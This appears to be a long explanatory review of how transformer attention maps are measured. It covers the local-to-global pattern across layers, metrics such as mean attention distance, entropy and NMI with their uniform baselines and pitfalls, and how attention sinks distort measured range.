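# Local and global attention across transformer layers, and what attention patterns show about learned structure

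## What attention maps are and what the local-to-global claim says

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items by repeatedly mixing information between them. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. It now underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and many systems for images, speech and video. The mixing mechanism is called attention. For each item, the network computes a set of shares that determine how much information it takes from every item in the sequence. Anyone who can run the model can also print those shares. Vaswani and colleagues plotted some in the original paper's appendix, and thought that many of the patterns were related to the syntax and meaning of the sentences.

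A commonly reported pattern in such plots is that items attend mostly to their neighbours in early layers and across the whole input in later ones. Item A "attends" to item B when B gets a large share in A's mix, which need not involve anything like human attention. Researchers often take this pattern as a sign that the network has learned how its material is built, from small parts up to wholes. How strongly the pattern supports this conclusion depends on what the shares measure.

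### One head, step by step

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text, small square patches in images, and short frames in audio. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the basic version of the original transformer), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately.

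Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, and each of these computations is called an attention head. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied nearly the same design to images and called it the vision transformer. Its "Large" version has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so a single photograph yields 384 attention maps. Any statement about "where the model looks" has to summarize these maps in some way.

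Inside a head, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the key as a label for the information a token offers and the value as the actual content. The query is then something like a search request. The whole computation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

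Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one per row, and d is the length of a key. Each entry of QKᵀ is a score, the dot product of one query and one key, which is a sum of d products. If the entries of the queries and keys were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the scores would have variance d, so long vectors would produce very large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such scores would push the softmax into a region where training barely makes progress, so they divided the scores by √d. The softmax exponentiates each scaled score and divides it by the total for the same query. The resulting attention weights are positive and sum to 1 for each query.

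This example uses invented numbers, with d = 4, for the query of "left" in the four tokens "Anna said she left". The query is (2, 2, 0, 0) and the key of "she" is (2, 1, 0, 0), so their dot product is 2×2 + 2×1 = 6. The remaining scores in the table are calculated the same way from the other keys.

| Token | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
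| Anna | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 | (10, 0) | (2.4, 0) |
| said | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 | (0, 10) | (0, 0.3) |
| she | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 | (5, 0) | (3.2, 0) |
| left | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The head's output for "left" is the sum of the last column, (5.6, 0.3). The four weights form one row of the head's attention map for this sentence, which has four rows, one per query. The attended tokens are 3, 2, 1 and 0 positions away from "left", and the average of these distances, weighted by attention, gives a mean attention distance of about 1.4 tokens.

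The map shows the weights but not the value vectors. In the example, "Anna" gets just over a third as much weight as "she" but contributes three quarters as much to the output, because its value vector is longer. "Left" gets 9 percent of the weight but contributes nothing.

### What surrounds the head

A head adds its output to a token's vector rather than replacing the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added at that position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, still describes transformers this way, with the stream as a shared channel through which the components exchange information.

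After the first layer, the vector at the position of "left" also contains some information from "she" and "Anna". A head in the tenth layer that attends to the neighboring position may therefore pick up information that came from hundreds of tokens away. People usually label the axes of an attention map with the input words at every layer, which is misleading for the later layers. *Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) points out that the later layers of BERT, an early language model from Google, attend over mixtures of tokens, so a map can accurately show what one head does with its own inputs and still be a poor guide to how the original words relate.

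Models that generate text use a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. BERT and the vision transformer do not use one. Positional encoding supplies information about order, which the attention formula lacks. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each token's vector, while Dosovitskiy and colleagues let the model learn its position vectors. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once. *RAGenome* (2026) cites a window of one million tokens for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, so two tokens in it can be adjacent or nearly a million positions apart.

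### Why a gradient in range looks like a discovery

The local-to-global claim appeals mostly because of a comparison with convolutional networks, the standard design for images before the vision transformer. A convolutional layer combines each position with a small, fixed neighbourhood. With filters three positions wide, each position in the first layer depends on itself and one neighbour on each side. In the second layer, those neighbours already contain information from their own neighbours, so each position depends on five inputs, and after ten layers it depends on 21. The set of inputs that can influence a position is its receptive field. It widens with depth because of how the network is designed, even without training.

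Vaswani and colleagues calculated that connecting any two positions in a sequence of length n takes on the order of n/k convolutional layers with filters of width k, or about log n to the base k if the filters skip positions in a suitable way. A single attention layer can connect them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write that locality is "baked into" each layer of a convolutional network, whereas the attention layers in a vision transformer are global from the first one on. At the start of training, the position vectors in their model do not encode which patches are next to each other.

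A transformer that attends to near tokens in its early layers and far ones in its later layers may have learned this pattern in training, though the architecture and the random starting weights can also favor certain distances. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) gives some evidence that training matters. It reported that large vision transformers did not learn to attend locally in their early layers when the training set was too small, and that these models also performed much worse.

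Versions of the claim now also appear in work on data other than images. The tutorial *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) says that early layers of language models often concentrate their attention weights on nearby tokens. *Prism Transformer* (2026) describes a "local-to-global gradient" in mean attention distance per layer, and *Emergent musical properties of a transformer under contrastive self-supervised learning* (2025) reports a transition from local to global attention, based on plots for a four-second music sample. The pattern is not universal. In the vision-language models studied in *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), which answer questions about pictures, the first layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the image and the deeper layers concentrate on small regions.

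Dosovitskiy and colleagues called attention distance "analogous to receptive field size" in convolutional networks, and many later readers have relied on that analogy, but the two measure different things. A receptive field includes everything that can reach a position through all the layers below, while attention distance covers one step in one layer. The convolutional counterpart of attention distance is filter width, which stays at three positions in every layer of the example above even as the receptive field grows.

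### Four claims under one name

"Early layers are local, late layers are global" is ambiguous because it can describe either a single attention step or the view accumulated across layers. *MEG-XL* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) trained a transformer on magnetic recordings of brain activity, with 2.5 minutes, or 191,000 tokens, per sample. Models trained on longer stretches were better at decoding which words a person had heard. The paper attributes this benefit to "selective, hierarchical attention", with local processing in early layers and global integration in later ones. It motivates long recordings partly by the way speech nests phonemes in syllables, syllables in words, and words in sentences. This account combines four claims that each need a different kind of evidence: an observation about attention weights, a statement about what later layers contain, an explanation of performance,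 and a suggestion about the structure of speech.

| Name | What it asserts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights claim | Attention weights reach further in later layers | Measuring attention maps |
| Information claim | Later layers hold information from further away | Tracing how much distant input tokens influence a later vector |
| Function claim | The model needs short range early and long range late | Blocking near or far attention in chosen layers and measuring the loss |
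| Data claim | The pattern mirrors a hierarchy in the data | Comparing models on data whose structure is known |

The weights claim can hold while the information claim fails. Suppose every head in the last layer gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token of a thousand-token page, and that token's value vector is close to zero. The maps would show very long-range attention, but the first token would contribute almost nothing to the heads' output. Such tokens are common and are called attention sinks. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) describes the sink as an attractor that does not convey semantic content.

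The reverse can also happen, with the receptive field growing across layers while each attention step stays short. *Longformer* (2020) is a transformer for long documents in which most tokens attend only within a fixed window, though a few chosen tokens attend to the whole document. Each layer extends the receptive field by one window, so with 12 layers and a window of 512 tokens it reaches 12 × 512 = 6,144 tokens at the top, even though no windowed step is longer in the last layer than in the first. Something similar happens in models whose attention is not restricted by design. In *Beyond Head Importance* (2026), a study of video transformers, the half of the heads with the shortest spatial range at first carried a disturbance to distant tokens more weakly than the other half, but gradually overtook it in deeper layers.

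In a transformer without windows or masks, every input token can influence every position after one layer, so the receptive field, in the strict sense, already covers the whole input and cannot grow. The information claim is therefore meaningful only if it is about how much distant tokens actually influence a vector. That influence has to be measured, and the weights of a single layer do not measure it.

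Even if later layers do hold distant information, the model may not need long-range attention to get it there. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) studies small transformers trained on chains of assignments in which each line depends on a parent line. Solving the last line requires information from the start of the chain. Twelve-layer models attended only one line back at a time, and blocking all attention beyond the parent line did not reduce their accuracy on six-line chains. Models that took longer steps, most of them shallower, lost between 3 and 49 percentage points of accuracy under the same restriction. In this task at least, how much a model needed long-range attention depended on how many layers it had to relay information.

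The function claim can also be true of data with no hierarchy. For example, a model might be given a string of random letters followed by an exact repeat, and have to predict the next letter of the repeat. If K came before R the first time, the right answer after the second K is R. A transformer can solve this in two steps. In the first layer, each position copies the identity of the letter just before it, so the position of R is marked "preceded by K". In the second layer, the query at the later K matches that mark, and an attention head fetches R from far back. Elhage and colleagues called the heads that do this second step "induction heads" and found that they develop only in models with at least two attention layers. The short-range step has to come first because it writes the mark that the distant search uses, not because the letters are nested like words inside phrases inside sentences.

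Hierarchical data also doesn't guarantee a gradient in the weights. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) compares two procedures for training a vision transformer with eight layers and eight heads per layer on the same collection of small photographs. With the newer procedure, attention was extremely local in the first layer and grew more global with depth. With the baseline procedure, no clear pattern appeared across layers, even though the photographs contained the same edges, parts and objects. A defender of the data claim could answer that the baseline model learned less of this structure, and the results of Raghu and colleagues on small training sets suggest this. But that answer limits the claim to well-trained models, and someone still has to show independently that the better model's gradient tracks the parts and wholes in the pictures.

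For text, the data claim usually includes a particular hierarchy. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) refers to an influential and much-criticised proposal about BERT, roughly that early layers process syntax and later layers process meaning. *Multiscale POD of Transformer Attention Fields* (Zeris, 2026) finds fine scales of attention in early layers and coarser ones later, and assigns the scales to linguistic levels, from character and word up to clause and discourse. The method uses no linguistic annotations, so it does not check whether a given distance in tokens corresponds to a clause. There is reason to doubt that it does. In "The keys that the man who lives upstairs left on the table are missing", "are" agrees with "keys", eleven words back, while the meaning of "hot dog" depends on two adjacent words.

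## How attention range is measured

The claim that attention reaches further in later layers is about attention weights, and a causal model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces about 76 million of them for a single passage of 1,024 tokens. Researchers have to summarize these weights in a few numbers per layer, and the same head can look local or global depending on how they do it.

### Mean attention distance

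Most studies start with the mean attention distance. For the query at position i it is

Dᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · |i − j|

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, averaged this over a set of Wikipedia sentences to get one figure for each head of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. Jeon and Ham (2026), in *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models*, use the same formula for models that fill in masked words anywhere in a text, so tokens on both sides of the query count.

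Image patches lie on a grid, so distance is measured in a straight line between two grid positions. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* divides this distance by the length of the grid's diagonal. Scores range from 0, for a patch that attends only to itself, to 1, for a corner patch that attends only to the opposite corner. On the paper's 8 × 8 grid, the diagonal is about 9.9 patch widths, so a patch that attends only to a horizontal or vertical neighbor scores about 0.10. Vision transformers often have an extra token that summarizes the image and has no grid position. The paper drops this token and rescales each query's remaining weights to sum to 1.

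A mean can come out the same for very different heads. Take a query with 100 earlier tokens, leave out the query's own token, and compare three invented heads:

| Head | Where the weight goes | Mean distance | Entropy | Share 65 or more back | Share 41 or more back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All on the token 50 back | 50 | 0 bits | 0 | 1 |
| B | Half on the token 1 back, half on the token 99 back | 50 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
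| C | 0.01 on each of the 100 tokens | 50.5 | 6.6 bits | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The description "attends about 50 tokens back" fits head A exactly. It is wrong for head B, which puts no weight near that distance, and it falsely suggests that head C selects particular tokens.

### Entropy and cutoffs

Attention entropy separates these three heads. Its formula is

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ log₂ αᵢⱼ

and the result is in bits. Raising 2 to that power gives the number of tokens over which a query would have to spread its weight evenly to get the same entropy: 1 for head A, 2 for head B and 100 for head C. Many papers divide by the largest possible entropy, so that 0 means a single token and 1 means an even spread.

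Entropy can't replace distance as a measure of attention range because it doesn't depend on where the attended tokens are. A head that puts all its attention on the previous token has an entropy of 0, and so does one that puts it all on a token 5,000 back. In GPT-2, Vig and Belinkov found a moderate correlation of 0.61 between the two measures across heads. But the head with the longest mean distance, 14.2 tokens, had one of the lowest entropies. It concentrated its attention on single words in repeated phrases, which often lie far apart.

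A third option is to add up all the weight beyond some cutoff W:

Fᵢ(W) = Σ αᵢⱼ, over all tokens j that are W or more positions back

There is no agreed cutoff between local and far attention. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, counts tokens 65 or more back as far, in windows of 2,048 tokens. Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, work with sequences of 32,000 tokens and treat the nearest 1,024 as local. A token 500 back is therefore far by Oskin's cutoff but local by the one in *BOSCH*. *ACC* (2026) sorts distances into bins and counts the last quarter of the bins as far, so its cutoff depends on the length of the text.

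The choice of cutoff can reverse how heads rank by attention range. With a cutoff of 65, head A in the table is purely local and head B has the longest range. With a cutoff of 41, head A has the longest range and head B has the shortest.

In a causal model, a very distant cutoff also limits the measure to relatively few queries and to tokens near the start of the text, where attention sinks usually sit. For example, a query and a token can be at least three quarters of the sequence apart only if the query is in the last quarter and the token is in the first.

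Ghaddar and colleagues also compute a "peak lag", the distance to the token with the most weight, and take the median over many examples. This works well for a head like A, but for head B a tiny change in the weights would move the peak lag from 1 to 99. Another of their scores counts an attention weight more when the model's error is more sensitive to it, so the score mixes the range of the weights with their importance for the task.

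### What even attention would score

These numbers are hard to interpret without the value for a head that weights all available tokens equally. A causal query at position t can attend to tokens between 0 and t − 1 positions back, so its mean distance under equal weighting is (t − 1)/2. The average over all queries in a sequence of n tokens is then (n − 1)/4, or about a quarter of the sequence length.

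In a bidirectional model, where tokens also attend to later ones, attention spread evenly over the sequence has an average distance of about half the sequence length for a query at either end and about a quarter for one in the middle. Averaged over all queries, the distance is about a third of the length. For a sequence of 1,024 tokens, this is 341 tokens, compared with 256 in a causal model. A comparison of GPT-2 with BERT could therefore show a large difference in range that comes entirely from the mask.

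These baselines change what some published figures mean. Vig and Belinkov's 14.2 tokens is a long distance for their sentences, which averaged only 27.7 tokens. Uniform attention over a sentence of that length scores about 7. On the 8 × 8 image grid, uniform attention scores about 0.42, so a head at 0.40 shows hardly any spatial preference.

*Keypoint Aware Masked Image Modelling* (2024) reports attention distances between 99.57 and 99.97 pixels for its vision transformer. If the images were 192 pixels wide and the patches 16, a common setup for masked image modelling, attention spread evenly across the image would average about 99.7 pixels. The model's attention would then be global only in the sense that it didn't distinguish between places.

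The share of attention that goes to distant tokens also needs a baseline. In windows of 2,048 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would put about 86 percent of it on tokens 65 or more positions back. Oskin measured at least 35 percent at that distance in Mistral-7B, an open language model, after excluding attention sinks. That share is large but much smaller than evenly spread attention would produce.

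The baseline also has to match the number of tokens each query can attend to. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) found average weights of about 0.0011 to 0.0021 on tokens 80 positions back, and compared them with an even share of 1/80, or 0.0125. This baseline is right for a query that can attend to 80 tokens. If the query could attend to 800, the even share would be 0.00125, and the measured weights would be about average.

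### Early tokens look local because they have little history

With causal attention, a query at position 5 can attend to only five tokens, including its own. Its mean attention distance therefore cannot exceed 4, and its entropy cannot exceed about 2.3 bits, whatever the head has learned. A study that averages over all positions mixes the heads' learned behavior with these limits.

*Prism Transformer* avoids most of this by scoring only the second half of its 1,024-token sequences, where every query has at least 512 earlier tokens. A head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens then scores about 384 tokens instead of 256. The same head can therefore appear to reach 50% farther because a study left out the early queries, and figures from studies with different rules are not comparable without a correction. Scoring only the second half also leaves some of the problem in place, since the last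 query still has about twice as many earlier tokens as the first one scored.

Early queries have few preceding tokens to attend to. This is true in every layer, so it cannot by itself make range rise with depth, but it can make a real rise look smaller. If a head spreads its attention evenly, including the early queries lowers its measured distance by a third, while a head that always attends to the previous token scores about 1 with or without them.

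### Position or content

A head may be local because it always prefers nearby tokens, or because the words it looks for happened to be nearby. Its mean distance is the same in both cases. Vig and Belinkov tried to separate them by comparing the attention maps of many inputs:

Variability = Σ |αᵢⱼ(x) − ᾱᵢⱼ| / (2 Σ αᵢⱼ(x))

Here ᾱᵢⱼ is the average weight from position i to position j over all inputs x, and both sums run over all inputs and positions. Suppose a query at a given position puts all its weight on one token in each of ten sentences. The variability is 0 if that token is always at the same position and 0.9 if it is at a different position each time. One GPT-2 head that attends to the previous token had a variability of 0.004. The measure needs many examples of each position, so Vig and Belinkov used only the first ten tokens of each sentence.

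Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, test the distinction more directly by swapping two blocks of the input. A head might give the two blocks average weights of 0.09 and 0.01 before the swap. If the weights in each place are the same afterwards, the head behaves positionally. If they become 0.01 and 0.09, they have moved with the words, and the head behaves symbolically. The paper scores both behaviors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two pairs of numbers have the same proportions. The head whose weights moved gets a symbolic score of 1 and a positional score of about 0.22.

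A head with weights of 0.05 and 0.05 before and after gets 1 on both scores. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can be fully positional and fully symbolic at once only if it attends evenly. High scores on both therefore suggest that the head isn't selecting anything. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) uses the same scores to study how positional and symbolic heads develop in training.

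Most real heads are somewhere in between. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates each attention weight as a positional factor times a content factor, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. In GPT-2's first layer, the positional factor was concentrated on nearby tokens, slowly decaying, or flat, and it depended only weakly on the current word. This matters for the claim that a gradient in range mirrors a hierarchy in the data, because a head with a strong built-in preference for nearby tokens would tend to look local even on scrambled text.

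Image researchers often use a related measure, normalized mutual information (NMI), which captures how much the query's location tells you about where its attention goes. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Growing to See*, compute it from a head's attention map as

NMI = (H(p) − H̄) / √(log N · H(p))

N is the number of patches, p is the average of all the map's rows, H(p) is the entropy of that average, and H̄ is the average entropy of the individual rows. If every patch attends to the same places, averaging the rows changes nothing, so H(p) equals H̄ and the NMI is 0. The NMI is 1 if every patch attends to exactly one patch and no two attend to the same one.

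Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues correctly say that NMI measures dependence on the query, which is different from locality. *UNIP* (2025) interprets a higher NMI as more local attention because NMI reaches its maximum of 1 when each patch attends only to itself. But any other one-to-one arrangement also gives an NMI of 1. For example, if every patch attends only to the patch on the exact opposite side of the image's center, the mean distance on an 8 × 8 grid is about 0.61, well above the 0.42 of even attention.

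### What averaging hides

Papers usually plot one point per layer, the attention distance averaged over all its heads. Suppose a layer has twelve heads, eleven of which attend 1 token back and one 301 tokens back. Its mean distance is 26 tokens, so it is plotted at the same value as a layer in which all twelve heads attend 26 tokens back.

Attention heads in the same layer can differ widely. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that the third layer of one vision transformer had a surprisingly high average normalized mutual information (NMI) because a few of its heads scored close to 1, while most of the model's heads depended only weakly on the query. Vig and Belinkov report that mean attention distance in GPT-2 has a standard deviation of 3.6 tokens across heads, with large differences even within a single layer.

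The result can also depend on whether heads are averaged before or after measurement. *Prism Transformer* points out that averaging the heads' distances gives the same result as averaging their maps and then computing one distance. This isn't true of entropy. If one head attends only to the token 1 back and another only to the token 99 back, both have an entropy of 0, but their averaged map looks like head B in the table above and has an entropy of 1 bit. A layer's averaged map can therefore show a spread that none of its heads has.

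Averaging over groups of layers can erase a pattern. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained a vision transformer by repeatedly adding four copied layers, and its attention varied between broad and narrow in a four-layer cycle. A plot that averaged each group of four layers into one point would have shown little of this cycle.

Averaging over inputs may distort less, at least when ranking heads. Jeon and Ham ranked heads by mean distance separately for each of 700 samples, and the average correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.94. But behavior can change even when the ranking is stable. When Urrutia and colleagues gave a language model a list of 256 people and their favorite colors, symbolic behavior predominated for questions about the first person, and the balance gradually reversed for people further down the list.

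Even the average for a single head can be a poor summary. Oskin sorted the non-sink weight of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into categories such as "previous token" and "17 to 64 tokens back". In the median head, the largest category held only 23 percent of that weight. The full distribution of distances is more informative for heads like these. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) plots it for every head of a model in which a head reads an earlier token only if there is an exact match. Of the model's 576 heads, 56 never had a match, so they have no attention distance and would be missing from any average.

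### Tokens or fractions of the input

Which of two models attends more globally can depend on whether distance is measured in tokens or as a fraction of input length. Suppose model A has a mean attention distance of 200 tokens on texts of 1,000 tokens, and model B has a mean of 800 on texts of 8,000. B attends four times as far in tokens, but A attends twice as far as a fraction of the input (0.20 against 0.10).

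Neither distance in tokens nor distance as a fraction of the text length suits every head. A head that always attends to the previous token has a distance of about 1 token at any length, but its normalized distance falls to an eighth of its value when the text grows from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, although its behavior is the same. If a head spreads its attention evenly, its distance in tokens grows eightfold over the same range, while its normalized distance hardly changes. Testing the same model at several lengths shows which measure better describes a given head.

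With images, patch size also affects the score. Attending to an adjacent patch scores 0.10 on an 8 × 8 grid but about 0.05 on a 14 × 14 grid. Measuring distance in pixels doesn't solve this, because *Inducing Spatial Locality* uses 4-pixel patches for one set of pictures and 8-pixel patches for another, so one step on the same grid covers twice as many pixels in the second set.

### What a careful report should state

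Researchers who report an attention range should give the formula, the unit, the input length, and the query positions they scored, so that others can use the figure. They should also say which tokens they removed, such as sinks, and whether they rescaled the remaining weights. If they call heads local or long-range, they should give the cutoff and check that the ranking holds with a different one. They should report every mean alongside the value for attention spread evenly over the allowed tokens, using the same mask and exclusions. They should also show the spread within the layer, preferably with a point for each head, and include entropy or a histogram of distances.

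Attention range can be reported in a sentence or two, as in this invented example: "We measured mean attention distance on 1,024-token passages, scoring positions 513 to 1,024 and leaving out weight on the first token. The 12 heads of layer 3 ranged from 1 to 310 tokens, with a median of 24, compared with about 383 for evenly spread attention." These figures show that most of the layer is local but at least one head isn't, a difference that a single layer average would have hidden.

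## Attention sinks and how they distort measured range

The sample report above leaves out the weight on the first token, which can change a head's measured range several hundredfold. Suppose a query at position 1,000 gives 57 percent of its weight to token 1 and 43 percent to token 999. Its mean attention distance is 0.57 × 999 + 0.43 × 1, or about 570 tokens. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the remaining weight to sum to 1 gives a distance of 1. Many heads in language models have attention patterns like this. The shorter distance usually describes them better, because the first token usually contributes very little to the head's output.

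### Why sinks form

Each query's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head cannot turn off by setting them all to zero, even though many heads are useful only occasionally. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. In their example, that token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream by default and a lot after an apostrophe.

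The causal mask lets every later query attend to the first token, which makes that token a convenient place for this unused weight. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention also never moves information from later tokens into the first token's vector.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the next steps in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers add very large numbers to a few entries of the first token's residual vector. Before each attention step, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. This leaves the first token's other entries close to zero, so its vector is nearly the same whatever the token was. Its key is therefore nearly constant too, and a head can learn queries that point in that key's direction. If 999 other tokens have equal scaled scores, a score about 7.2 higher gives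 the first token 57 percent of the attention weight.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token in LLaMA3-8B has a much longer residual vector than other tokens but much shorter keys and values. It gets high attention scores because of its key's direction, despite the key's short length. The attention weight on it is mostly harmless because its value vector is short.

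### From a memory problem to competing explanations

Vig and Belinkov noticed this behavior in 2019 and called it "null attention". Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the name "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted models to process endless text without storing all of it. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content.

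Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, connected sinks to the enormous residual entries, which they called massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. Setting four of them to zero cut average accuracy on a set of tests from 69 to 37 percent, but replacing them with their average values changed almost nothing. The model evidently relies on them as constants that hardly depend on the text. They also found that the sinks add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position. On this account, a sink works as a bias term, a fixed quantity added regardless of the input.

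Gu and colleagues tested the role of the softmax by training small models. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of its weight on average. With ordinary attention, 18 percent of heads qualified. When they replaced the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1, under 1 percent did, and the models predicted text about equally well. When they kept the new function but made its weights sum to 1, 30 percent qualified. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) later proved that, on a task where a model must act only after a trigger, a one-layer softmax model whose error approaches zero has to put nearly all its attention on the beginning token at every position where it should not act. A model without softmax normalization can solve the same task with no sink. The proof covers only that kind of task, but the apostrophe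 head shows that real models do something similar.

Barbero and colleagues asked why having so many inactive heads would help a model. Each attention layer mixes the tokens' vectors, and repeated mixing in a deep model can make them hard to tell apart. Weight on a sink slows the mixing. If this is the reason for sinks, they should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. With the total amount of training text held constant, small models trained on 128-token sequences developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer sequences developed many. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with an average attention weight of more than 0.8 on the first token was 46 percent in the smallest model and 78 percent in the largest. The evidence on size is mixed, however, because Gu and colleagues had found a clear increase with size in only one of the five model families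 they compared.

In another test, Barbero and colleagues found that changing one word of a prompt disturbed the other tokens' vectors in Gemma 7B much more when the beginning token was removed. This result is harder to interpret because models that always have this token in training can break down without it. In the paper's own small models, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

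These accounts can all be partly true, since a constant that lets heads stay inactive would also slow mixing. Sun, Canziani and colleagues add that sinks bias some heads towards short-range dependencies. If so, a sink can raise a head's measured attention distance while making the information it collects more local. They also showed that massive activations are not essential to sinks. Changing how the model rescales its vectors shrank the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, but the share of sinks fell only from 46 to 42 percent.

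If sinks let heads stay inactive, giving heads another way to do so should make sinks unnecessary. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by learned numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. This gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and the model's predictions improved slightly. For a query at position 1,000, that reduction cuts the first token's contribution to the mean attention distance from about 467 tokens to about 48.

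Sinks now differ between model families for this reason. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that sinks are weaker in Qwen3-Next, which has a gate, and absent from the input tokens of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has separate learned sinks to absorb the weight. Comparing the raw attention distance of these models with that of an older Llama would mostly show differences in how they handle unused attention.

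### False gradients and hidden ones

Sinks alone can create a depth gradient in measured range if they take a larger share of attention in some layers than in others. Xiao and colleagues averaged attention scores in Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences. The first two layers gave more weight to recent tokens, and all later layers attended heavily to the first token. A plot of mean attention distance would show this as a change from local to global attention. But Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations first appear in the output of this model's second layer, and that attention concentrates on the affected tokens from the third layer on. So the apparent jump in range occurs where the sink forms.

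The table shows two invented models, each with one head per layer and a query at position 1,000.

| Model and layer | Share on first token | Where the rest goes | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 0.05 | 1 token back | 51 |
| A, late | 0.80 | 1 token back | 799 |
| B, early | 0.80 | 1 token back | 799 |
| B, late | 0.20 | 500 tokens back | 600 |

Model A appears to have a steep local-to-global gradient, but apart from the sink it attends only to the previous token. In model B, the reach of the non-sink attention grows from 1 token to 500, but the measured distance falls. Sink shares also vary widely in real models. Oskin found layers of Mistral-7B with shares from about 35 to 84 percent.

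Text length has a similar effect. The head with the 57/43 split has a mean distance of 57 tokens at position 100, 570 at position 1,000 and 5,700 at position 10,000. The mean grows because the first token is farther away, not because the head has learned to use longer contexts. Averaged over a whole text, attention to the first token adds its share of the weight times about half the text length to the mean distance. Evenly spread causal attention has a mean distance of a quarter of the text length, so any head that puts more than half its weight on the first token measures as more global than one that spreads its attention evenly.

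Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, trained small transformers to decide whether arithmetic expressions are well formed. The largest, trained on expressions of up to 12 tokens, classified unnested ones of 1,000 tokens perfectly. To see whether it relied on neighboring tokens, Wei divided the mean attention distance by the sequence length and got scores between 0.28 and 0.38, compared with about 0.33 for uniform attention. But the attention maps showed that almost all the weight from every query went to a few tokens, typically near the start.

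Wei describes this attention as slightly more dispersed than uniform, but only the distances support this. When every query attends to the same single token, the distance score is about 0.5 if that token is at either end of the sequence and 0.25 if it is in the middle. A score of 0.33 can therefore come from either a sink or even attention. Entropy would distinguish the two. Wei also suggests that the tokens pool their information at these few positions and read the answer back from there. If so, these positions contribute to the computation and "sink" is a misleading name, but attention maps alone cannot show whether this happens.

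### Sinks in images

In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that sinks in vision transformers usually sit on background patches with little information. Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier found massive activations in large vision transformers from the CLIP and DINOv2 families but not in one from the MAE family. The affected patches varied between images, and the activations appeared only in the later layers. A sink that forms in those layers can therefore change the measured range, and whether the range rises or falls depends on the image. On an 8 × 8 grid, if every patch attends only to one sink, the normalized distance is about 0.55 for a sink in the corner and 0.31 for one next to the center, compared with 0.42 when attention is spread evenly over all patches.

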